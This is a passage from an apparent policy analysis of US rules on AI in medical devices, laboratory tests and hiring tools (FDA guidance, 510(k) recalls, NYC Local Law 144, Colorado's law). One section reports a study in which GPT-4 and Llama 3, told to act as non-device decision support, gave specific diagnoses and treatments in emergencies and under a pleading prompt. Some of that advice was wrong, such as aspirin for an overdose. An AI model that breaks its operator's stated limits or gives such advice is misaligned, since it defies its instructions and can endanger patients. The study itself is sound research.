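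A later administration could withdraw enforcement discretion without asking Congress. The FDA could have given developers more certainty by reinterpreting the criterion itself, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why it did not. The agency also made the changes without inviting public comment, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) raises the possibility of a court challenge to the guidance for that reason.

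FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. That seems right for software that reads scans or raises urgent alarms. The change is larger for risk scores, which the FDA expressly treated as device functions in 2022 and now leaves unregulated in several of its examples.

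### Blood pressure as wellness

The FDA loosened its policy on general wellness products on the same day. In July 2025 it had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimates blood pressure. The FDA argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the product was therefore a medical device even if WHOOP tied it to wellness. WHOOP publicly disagreed and called the estimate a wellness feature, according to Arnold & Porter.

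The FDA abandoned its argument in the 2026 policy. It now gives a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of a wellness product, provided that the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no medical claims. The agency still does not treat a glucose sensor with microneedles as low-risk, even if its maker tells people with diabetes not to use it, because the sensor pierces the skin. This part of the policy concerns physical hazard, which a company cannot change by rewording its advertisements.

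The statute itself excludes low-risk software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. If the company also claims that healthy habits may reduce the risk of diabetes, it relies instead on the FDA's enforcement discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

Under these conditions, a wristband may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a reading is out of range, but it can't call the reading abnormal or name a disease without losing its legal category. This restriction doesn't make users any safer, and Gonzalez and Newberger expect it to confuse them. Someone whose blood pressure is dangerously high might ignore a vague suggestion that she would have followed if she had known the reason.

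### Reviewing the basis of a language model's advice

The criterion on independent review is especially difficult for large language models to meet. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) gives three reasons why they fail it. First, the model's answer comes from calculations that predict the next piece of text, and a doctor cannot inspect these as a chain of medical reasoning. If the doctor asks for an explanation, the model generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Second, its citations may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. Third, it usually presents one confident recommendation without showing how uncertain it is.

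Xu illustrates the danger with an imaginary patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. A model recommends the full dose of the blood thinner apixaban and cites a nonexistent guideline in support. The prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. A busy doctor finds the explanation convincing and approves the full dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

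The first of these objections may rest on a stricter standard than the law sets. The FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, along with the patient information that the software used or lacked. It does not expect doctors to follow every calculation. A tool could quote the relevant lines of the apixaban label beside the patient's age, weight and kidney results, so that a doctor could check the dose without understanding the model.

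This works for a narrow tool, but a general chatbot answers questions that nobody has validated it for. The criterion also requires only that the software be intended to enable review, so a company can meet it even if doctors rarely look at the sources. New York City's rules on hiring software raise a similar problem of token human review.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion on independent review. This is because it believes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, gets worse when people have little time.

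### Two models told to follow the rules

A developer might try to keep a language model outside device law by instructing it to behave like excluded software. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this with the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. They also told it that it could support a health professional's judgment but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

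The researchers then gave each model three requests. The first asked for advice on preventive care, the second described an emergency, and the third added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They used five emergency scenarios (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke and opioid overdose) and ran each five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request.

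| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 began to give device-like advice in four of its answers on preventive care but replaced the text with a refusal. In the emergencies, the models named specific diagnoses and treatments despite their instructions. The plea meant to make them break the rules led to lower shares of device-like answers than the plain emergency request.

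Weissman and colleagues describe all the suggestions as clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected advice, which lists aspirin as Llama 3's recommendation for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

Both models are far behind current ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a chatbot would break such instructions today. The January 2026 guidance affects the result less, because the FDA still treats specific advice in emergencies as a device function. The experiment also shows a problem that better models will not solve. The company states an intended use once, but each user decides what to ask, and in an emergency the most helpful answer may be one that the exclusion forbids, such as telling a bystander to give naloxone after an overdose, which may save a life.

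The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific use, which does not suit a model that can answer questions from every branch of medicine. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new authorisation for general decision support, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to test the safety of something so broad.

### Sepsis alarms and opioid scores

Urgency affects whether FDA considers a program a device. A program that scans hospital records and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device in FDA's view even if it uses only ordinary medical information, because the alarm is a specific output and supports an urgent decision. A program that lists guideline treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia can be excluded from the device definition, although pneumonia can lead to sepsis.

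Slower decisions can also do serious harm. Bamboo Health's NarxCare scores patients' risk of harm from opioids, using factors such as the number of doctors who have prescribed for them and the number of pharmacies they have used. More than 20 states have built it into their prescription-tracking databases. Wang and colleagues report that the FDA did not review NarxCare before it went on sale, and that there are a growing number of reports of patients being refused pain treatment because of such scores.

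Researchers tried to rebuild the scoring model from Bamboo Health's public documentation, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four patients flagged as high-risk belong in that group. The rebuilt models had a precision between 0.01 and 0.32.

This does not show that NarxCare is inaccurate. Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, while the researchers had to use other outcomes, such as whether a patient later received medication for opioid addiction. Only about 1% of the patients in the California data received it, and precision tends to be low when an outcome is that rare. The researchers accept that the comparison is limited, but their stronger point is that nobody outside the company can find out why the figures differ, because parts of the model are secret.

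It is unclear whether NarxCare is legally a device. Wang and colleagues argue that risk scores are device functions, but they rely on a statement that the FDA deleted in January 2026. The agency might now choose not to regulate a score if it uses accepted medical information and lets doctors review its basis. A score with secret elements may well fail the second condition, which would make it a device that has never been reviewed.

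### Health chatbots and their disclaimers

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before, or instead of, seeing a doctor. In the FDA's view, software that gives patients recommendations about a disease meets the definition of a device, but that definition depends on what the company intends. An article in the National Law Review argues that the FDA cannot regulate a chatbot unless the company promotes or encourages its use for medical advice, even if the company knows people use it that way.

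This gives the makers of general chatbots a reason to say that their products are not for medical decisions. The disclaimer is evidence of intended use but is not conclusive. In its wellness policy, FDA also looks at advertising, the user interface and what the product does, and expects them all to match the stated purpose.

The phone app Health Tracker: BP Monitor shows why a disclaimer should not be enough. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, estimate that it had been downloaded more than five million times by June 2024. When users first opened the app, it told them that it was no substitute for professional advice, then offered them an "AI Doctor", based on GPT-4 and presented as a cardiologist or another specialist. When the researchers described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight,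 which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung, the app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app's claimed medical purpose makes it a medical device despite the disclaimer.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a more contested case. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, and that the FDA should regulate it. OpenAI cannot easily argue that a product made for health questions is general-purpose. It could still say that the product only provides information, as a medical encyclopaedia does. That is plausible when a user asks what causes chest pain, but less so when she uploads her test results and asks what is wrong with her, and the same chatbot may answer both questions.

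The January guidance does not discuss medical chatbots for doctors or consumers. Makary has said the FDA plans a new risk-based framework for AI, which would reduce regulation further and put more emphasis on monitoring products after sale. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter about chatbots that companies market for almost any use.

### The case for trusting doctors

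Much of the software that the Cures Act excludes prevents ordinary mistakes. It warns a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug or that a colleague has already ordered the same test, or reminds her that a screening is due. If every such tool had to wait for FDA review, patients would suffer avoidable errors in the meantime. Doctors already rely on textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator has approved, and they are responsible for their decisions.

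The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* extends this argument to urgent decisions, which doctors make throughout their working lives. It also notes that the FDA cites only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That evidence is thin, but experience with emergencies does not give a doctor time to check where an alarm came from, and lack of time is the FDA's main concern.

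Relying on the doctor's judgment makes most sense when she can check the software's advice against something she knows or can quickly look up, such as a drug label. She cannot do this with a risk score whose formula is secret. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, agree that the agency has at times been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and suggested diagnoses can harm patients if they are not properly validated.

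The FDA recommends that developers of excluded software give doctors their validation results. However, a company usually decides for itself whether its software meets the four criteria, and if it concludes the software is not a device, it does not have to register the product or tell the FDA. A European provider that declares its hiring tool not high-risk must still enter it in a database.

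## US medical devices: the route to market sets the evidence

Software that reads medical scans falls outside the exclusions Congress wrote for decision support software, so it is a medical device. How much its maker must prove to the FDA depends largely on whether a similar device is already on the market.

Many low-risk devices need no FDA review before sale. Most others take one of three routes. The counts in the table come from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. Two of them were exempt from review.

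| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | One with a comparable predecessor | "Substantial equivalence" to the predecessor | 877 |
| De Novo classification | A new type with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk class | The same assurance, typically with clinical trials | 2 |

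Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. It must also name an earlier device with the same intended use, called the *predicate*. If the two devices use different technology, the manufacturer must show that the new one is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data but does not always require it. Gaffney (2014) explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on 'Substantial Equivalence' Process* that the company can rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence.

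Artera's ArteraAI Prostate software uses biopsy images to estimate how likely a prostate cancer is to spread. It had no predicate, so it went through De Novo classification with a clinical study of 886 patients. The FDA then created a new device type for software that predicts the course of a cancer from digital images, and a competitor with a similar program can now name Artera's as its predicate. If the competitor had finished first, Artera could have taken the easier route with the same software and the same danger to patients. The competitor may still have to pass particular tests, which the FDA can require through the "special controls" it attaches to a new device type.

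The system has a sensible purpose. FDA's 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, warns that a narrow reading of equivalence would put newcomers at a disadvantage against companies with older products, while a broad one would let new risks onto the market without adequate control. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014) defends the route as right for most devices and reports that about 98% of those needing review used it. If nine programs already measure the same heart chamber in the same way, a full trial of a tenth would probably teach doctors little.

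### How comparisons drift

A company usually picks a recently cleared device as its predicate, according to an archived FDA page. That device may have had its own predicate, and so on back to a De Novo device or one sold before May 1976, when Congress created the system. The company doesn't have to compare its new device with the first one in the chain.

Small losses can therefore add up. Suppose the first program in a chain finds 90% of tumours, and each successor's rate is two percentage points lower than the one before. A small study could easily miss that difference, so the FDA could accept every comparison even though the fifth successor finds only 80%. Successors may also improve, but the route does not require anyone to check the whole chain.

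The technology can change too. The first program may have measured tumours with fixed rules, and a later one may use a neural network that makes different kinds of mistakes. A good trial of the first program is then little evidence about the later one. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules do not stop a company from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate. The FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates in 2023 but had not finalised it by August 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

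Many AI devices have reached the market this way without published clinical evidence. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study reported for 505 of the 903 devices. The makers of 218 stated that they had done no such study, and the documents for the other 180 did not specify. Only 12 of the studies were randomised. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for a longer list of devices and found three that researchers had tested on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Three is very few for a list that includes diagnostic tools, although not every device needs such a test, since software that sharpens a scan affects survival only indirectly.

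### Recalls and missing studies

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, about 6%. One fault can produce several events, and a recalled product may stay on the market if the company can fix it with a software update.

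About 43% of the 182 events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

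In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker's group had studied. Companies had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% where this information was missing.

Much of this threefold gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device combining software and hardware, with no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without. These figures are very uncertain. Missing information raised the hazard of recall by a factor of 1.39, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be zero. They still count it as an association because they required only an 80% probability that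 the factor was above 1.

Their model may also understate the effect. By design, it shrinks weak effects towards zero, and it adjusts for faults that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor testing lets through faults that lead to recalls, that adjustment hides part of the harm done by poor testing.

The earlier study, by Lee and colleagues, did not adjust for whether devices included hardware, which is a serious problem. In Ren's data, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only products. Some of the risk that Lee and colleagues link to missing validation may therefore come from ordinary mechanical faults. They also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early. Large companies may also sell more units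 and hear about more faults.

Neither study can show that the 510(k) route itself causes recalls, because almost no AI device took another route. According to Windecker and colleagues, companies recalled 42 of the 877 cleared devices, none of the 22 De Novo devices and one of the two with premarket approval. Even if De Novo devices had the same recall rate as cleared ones, the chance of seeing no recalls among 22 would be about one in three.

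Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the Lee study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) route does not require them, and that this is one of the most important causes of the recalls. The first claim is plausible, but the data do not establish the second. The two studies mainly compare cleared devices that have published evidence with cleared devices that lack it. This comparison supports asking for more evidence within the 510(k) route more than it supports abolishing the route.

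Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company cannot recall a device for errors that nobody has noticed, and a company that monitors its device carefully may issue more recalls than a careless competitor.

Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would make a predicate less valuable. The FDA has begun to consider hazard more directly for generative AI devices, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two measures of risk: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither depends on what another company has already sold. The Chamber wants the FDA to use these measures when it decides what evidence to expect.

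### Updates agreed in advance

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change meets this standard. If it decides that the change is not significant, it documents the decision and keeps selling the device, according to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide.

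That arrangement suits an infusion pump better than machine-learning software, which a company may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed *predetermined change control plans*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the device must achieve. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

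Artera validated its ArteraAI Prostate software on images from one Philips scanner model, and the software might read images from another scanner differently. A plan for the device lets Artera test other scanners itself and add them without new 510(k) submissions.

A planned change is therefore allowed if the plan covers it and the device passes the agreed tests, whether or not the change is significant. The FDA reviews the method once, before any results exist, and does not check the results before the update reaches patients. This works well for a list of scanners and a fixed accuracy test, but a plan to retrain a model on whatever data arrives would be much harder to judge in advance. Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* stresses that companies must specify, validate and tightly control changes to live algorithms.

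A plan also makes it easier to correct faults that the manufacturer foresaw, whereas the EU's exemption for older systems can reward a company for leaving them unchanged. Congress limited one source of drift by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan.

### Selling the result instead of the software

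A company can often avoid all three routes by keeping its software in-house and selling test results. A *laboratory-developed test* is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A doctor sends in a sample, and the laboratory applies its own method and returns only the result. If the laboratory packaged the method as a kit for other laboratories, the kit would be a device.

The FDA mostly left laboratory-developed tests alone after 1976, when hospital laboratories typically ran them by hand and in small numbers. Central laboratories have since begun selling complex tests nationwide, some of them based on algorithms. The EU's exemption for devices that hospitals make for themselves excludes industrial-scale manufacture, but the American practice has no comparable limit on volume.

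In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this, adding "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of in vitro diagnostic products. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, reports the agency's estimates that the rule would initially cover about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over two decades. The FDA planned to phase it in over four years and to spare some tests, including most of those already in use.

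Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down. The FDA had argued that a test is a system of physical parts, such as reagents and instruments, and remains a device no matter who assembles it. Jordan held that a device is a physical product and that a laboratory test is a professional service. He reasoned that a radiologist who uses a device to take an X-ray does not become a device manufacturer by reading it. He added that the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 law on laboratories, would have had little purpose if device law already covered laboratory tests.

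The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule in September 2025. Papagiannopoulos thinks the court's reasoning could also help companies that offer AI diagnosis as a service. It might, but the comparison with radiologists is weaker when software does the reading. Software is not a physical object either, but in 2016 Congress excluded only some kinds of software from the definition of a device, which makes little sense unless other kinds can be devices.

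The FDA still claims authority over software that laboratories use in their tests. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) warns that an algorithm may need review even if the test that uses it does not. It expects little enforcement, however, perhaps because the agency fears another lawsuit. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

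### One prostate test in two channels

Before the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate in 2025, doctors could already order a laboratory-developed test from Artera that was based on the same technology. Artera still offers that test, which is not identical to the authorised product.

| | Laboratory test | Authorised software |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the test | Artera's laboratory | Other qualified pathology laboratories |
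| Input | Biopsy images and clinical data | Biopsy images only |
| Output | The likely course of the cancer and the benefit of treatment | The 10-year risks of spread and of death from the cancer |
| Route to market | Laboratory-developed test | De Novo classification |

Artera claims more for the laboratory test, which also predicts whether a treatment will help. The company says that several large randomised trials have validated its platform, so the test's lack of FDA authorisation does not mean it lacks evidence. The legal position changed because Artera wanted other laboratories to perform the test. Where the computation happens makes little difference, since even in the authorised version a pathologist uploads the images and Artera's own servers calculate the risk.

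The FDA's review produced public information that the laboratory route does not require. In the study of 886 patients, the cancer spread within ten years in an estimated 3.3% of those the software rated low-risk and 28.1% of those it rated high-risk. But among African American patients rated low-risk, the estimate was 9.0%, above the 8.1% average for all patients. The study included only 72 African American patients, so this estimate is uncertain, and the FDA tells doctors to take that into account. The laboratory test uses more data and may perform differently.

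By April 2026 the FDA had authorised only seven AI algorithms that analyse whole-slide pathology images, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). The agency has no list of the algorithms that laboratories run as their own tests, because the part of the 2024 rule requiring laboratories to list them never took effect.

### The laboratories' reply

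Laboratories object to being called unregulated. Under CLIA, every laboratory needs a certificate, and a laboratory that develops complex tests must have a director who is a doctor or holds a relevant doctorate. Inspectors visit regularly, and several times a year the laboratory must analyse samples sent to test its accuracy. New York also reviews some tests before laboratories may use them. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the groups that sued the FDA, says that laboratory-developed molecular tests have performed excellently in such accuracy checks for at least a decade.

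These checks establish whether a laboratory measures correctly, but not *clinical validity*, which is whether the measurement gives a doctor accurate information about the patient's condition. A laboratory could run a prostate algorithm correctly and get the same score from the same slide every time, even if the score did not predict how the cancer would develop. Clinical validity matters more for AI that predicts how a disease will develop, and Papagiannopoulos notes that no federal rule now covers it for most laboratory-developed tests.

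The association accepts part of this criticism. In September 2026 it asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers CLIA, to explicitly require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of their tests. It says they already do so as good practice. But the evidence it would accept ranges from clinical trials to case histories. Since the laboratory would choose among them, an algorithm with only weak evidence behind it might still meet the requirement.

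A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would put laboratory-developed tests under an expanded CLIA, with added requirements on validity and on monitoring after sale. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The physician Kaitlin Sundling reports in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026) that a professional society expects CMS, by contrast, to propose looser rules for laboratories. If CMS loosens them, laboratories will find it harder to argue that CLIA makes FDA review unnecessary.

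## Hiring tools in New York City: how much the human decides

New York City's law on hiring software applies only if an employer gives the software enough weight in its decisions. An employer can therefore avoid the law by giving the software less weight, without changing the software itself, much as an American laboratory can avoid device review by keeping its software in-house.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". Employers use these tools "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The tools use AI, statistics or similar computational methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

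An employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's *impact ratio* is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 from continuing to use the tool.

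### What "substantially assist" means

The phrase could cover almost any software that a recruiter takes seriously. DCWP defined it much more narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

- it relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
- it uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
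- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's ratings of the CV and covering letter 30% each, the law applies. If the employer instead weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, because the score does not outweigh any other criterion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* also uses equal weighting to show how an employer can fall outside the law.

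The change may have little effect on who gets the job. If the recruiter gives nearly everyone between 70 and 75 points for each document, her two ratings can separate two applicants by at most 3.3 points in the final result. If the software's scores range from 20 to 95, they can separate the same applicants by 25 points. The software then determines most of the ranking, even though its official weight is no greater than the covering letter's.

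An employer can also leave the law's scope by adding a human step. For example, if software previously chose applicants by itself, the employer could have a recruiter read every CV and give her own opinion at least as much weight as the software's score. A final interview would not be enough if the software had already rejected most applicants by itself, because the law covers tools that screen people out at any stage.

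The council might have welcomed employers actually giving their recruiters more say. Changing the weights only on paper is closer to avoision, but an outsider would struggle to tell which an employer had done.

### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the law's effects a few months after enforcement began. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates or were leading internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

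| Employers | Number | Published a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study does not show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer may use no hiring software, or may have decided that its software does not substantially assist its decisions. It may also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*: an outsider cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or lawfully excluded itself from it, because only the employer knows how it makes its decisions. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

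Employers' replies suggest that they commonly decide the law does not cover them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

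Some employers seem to have misread the rule. The students found companies stating that they did not rely solely on their software, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) similarly misdescribes the audit duty as applying to employers that "depend solely on AI".

Employers who know the law applies also have a reason not to publish their audits. An impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's penalties. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The published audits therefore probably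 understate how often tools fall below 0.8.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By early November 2024, they had found 116 bias audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it scores people. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told the legal news service Law360 that employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply to them.

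Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. The rule would cover some scores that recruiters barely look at, but jobseekers would have the same protection at every employer using the same software. The EU's AI Act is closer to this approach, although it exempts systems that only prepare for a human assessment.

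### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies.

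The city has not confirmed these potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and method, and how the companies published the results. The sample came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company in it had already accepted that the law might apply. The comparison shows that the city missed problems among employers that published audits, but it cannot show how many of those that published nothing should have done so.

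DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. That was unlikely to work, because an applicant who has received no notice may not know that software scored her. Applicants who suspected it had trouble reporting it. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

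Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive action from DCWP in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff than before. More inspectors would help find employers that misdescribe their hiring process, but the narrow definition would still let an employer leave the law's scope by giving the score the same weight as other criteria.

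### Colorado rewrites its trigger

Colorado passed a broader AI law in May 2024. It applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, including those about jobs, but it never took practical effect. Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

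On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new trigger is whether the technology "materially influences" a decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This test is wider than New York's. A score that counts for a third of the result would trigger Colorado's law.

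Colorado's replacement law has a wider trigger but imposes lighter duties. It requires no yearly bias audit and drops the impact assessments that the 2024 act required (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). An employer must tell applicants that it uses the technology, and must explain the technology's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for corrections to her data and for "meaningful human review", but the employer must provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

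Human review is thus a remedy in Colorado, not an exemption from the law. The act defines it as review by someone who has the training and authority to change the decision, looks at the primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output, and does "not default to the system output".

Employers will still have some room to argue that the act does not cover their tools. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, although a summary that leaves out an applicant's main qualification could lead to her rejection. It also excludes databases, and sellers of software that stores CVs and orders search results may be tempted to claim that exclusion. The attorney general can limit such arguments by adopting rules on what counts as material influence, including presumptions and "objective indicators".

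### When people follow the score

New York's rule assumes that a tool matters less when a person has a larger formal role. But a recruiter with 300 applications and an afternoon to read them has good reason to accept the software's ranking. Overruling it takes effort, and she may have to justify her choice if the person she hires does the job badly. Seeing the score before the CV can also affect how she reads the CV. A doctor who can check a program's sources but has no time is in much the same position.

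A real example comes from lending, where banks decide on loans using scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that predict whether people will repay their debts. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a German court found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", even if a bank employee took part. A human step can therefore leave nearly all the results unchanged. This does not prove that the employees relied on the scores too much, since a careful employee might usually agree with an accurate score.

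A person may also be no fairer than the software. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. An applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 cannot tell whether the recruiter would do better or worse.

### The score as the decision

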